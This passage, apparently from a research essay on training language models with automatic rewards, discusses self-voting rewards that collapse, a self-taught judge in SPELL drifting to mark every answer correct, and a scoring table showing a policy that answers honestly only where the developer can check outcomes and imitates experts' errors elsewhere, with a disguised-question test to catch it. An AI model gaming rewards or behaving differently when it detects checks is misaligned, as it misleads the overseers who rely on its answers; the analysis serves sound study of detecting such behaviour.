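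Training without human judgment or other outside evidence has worked poorly over long runs. One method has the policy answer a question many times and rewards the most common answer. Accuracy can improve at first and then collapse as the policy settles on answers that merely agree with each other. In a system called SPELL, a judge that learned only from its own majority votes could drift until it marked every answer correct. Checking the judge against questions with known answers limited the drift.

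Evidence is mixed on whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. In their survey, Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. A model trained by playing language games against itself also improved on tasks outside those games. But in another study, reasoning learned from checkable problems helped much less with general questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that such conflicts often reflect how well the starting model already suits the task being tested. An expert's answers are therefore not a general limit on a model's ability, but it remains unclear how far ability spreads to fields where answers can't be checked.

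If ability does spread, the problem of the two reporters becomes more pressing. A model that became better at medicine by solving mathematics problems could correctly answer questions that the experts who wrote its reference answers can't, but its medical reward would still come from matching them. Checking some medical questions against outcomes would help, because a policy that repeats the experts' mistakes would lose marks on those questions. Suppose 900 questions are scored against reference answers and another 100 against outcomes, and experts are wrong on 10% of each set. The table shows the marks for three policies, each of which could answer every question correctly. In the last column, the developer has replaced the 90 reference questions that experts get wrong with ones they get right, but experts are still wrong on ten of the questions scored against outcomes.

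| What the policy answers | Marks with the original references | Marks if every reference is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always what the expert would say | 990 | 990 |
| Always the right answer | 910 | 1,000 |
| The right answer where an outcome check applies, the expert's elsewhere | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An honest policy scores lowest with the original references. Replacing the questions that experts get wrong raises its score above that of pure imitation, but a policy that switches between honesty and imitation still ties with the honest one. To switch, the policy has to recognize which questions the developer can check. A developer could test for this by taking cases where later results showed that the experts were wrong and writing them as ordinary requests for an expert opinion. If the policy answered openly checked questions correctly but repeated the experts' mistakes on the disguised ones,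 the developer would know that it was switching.
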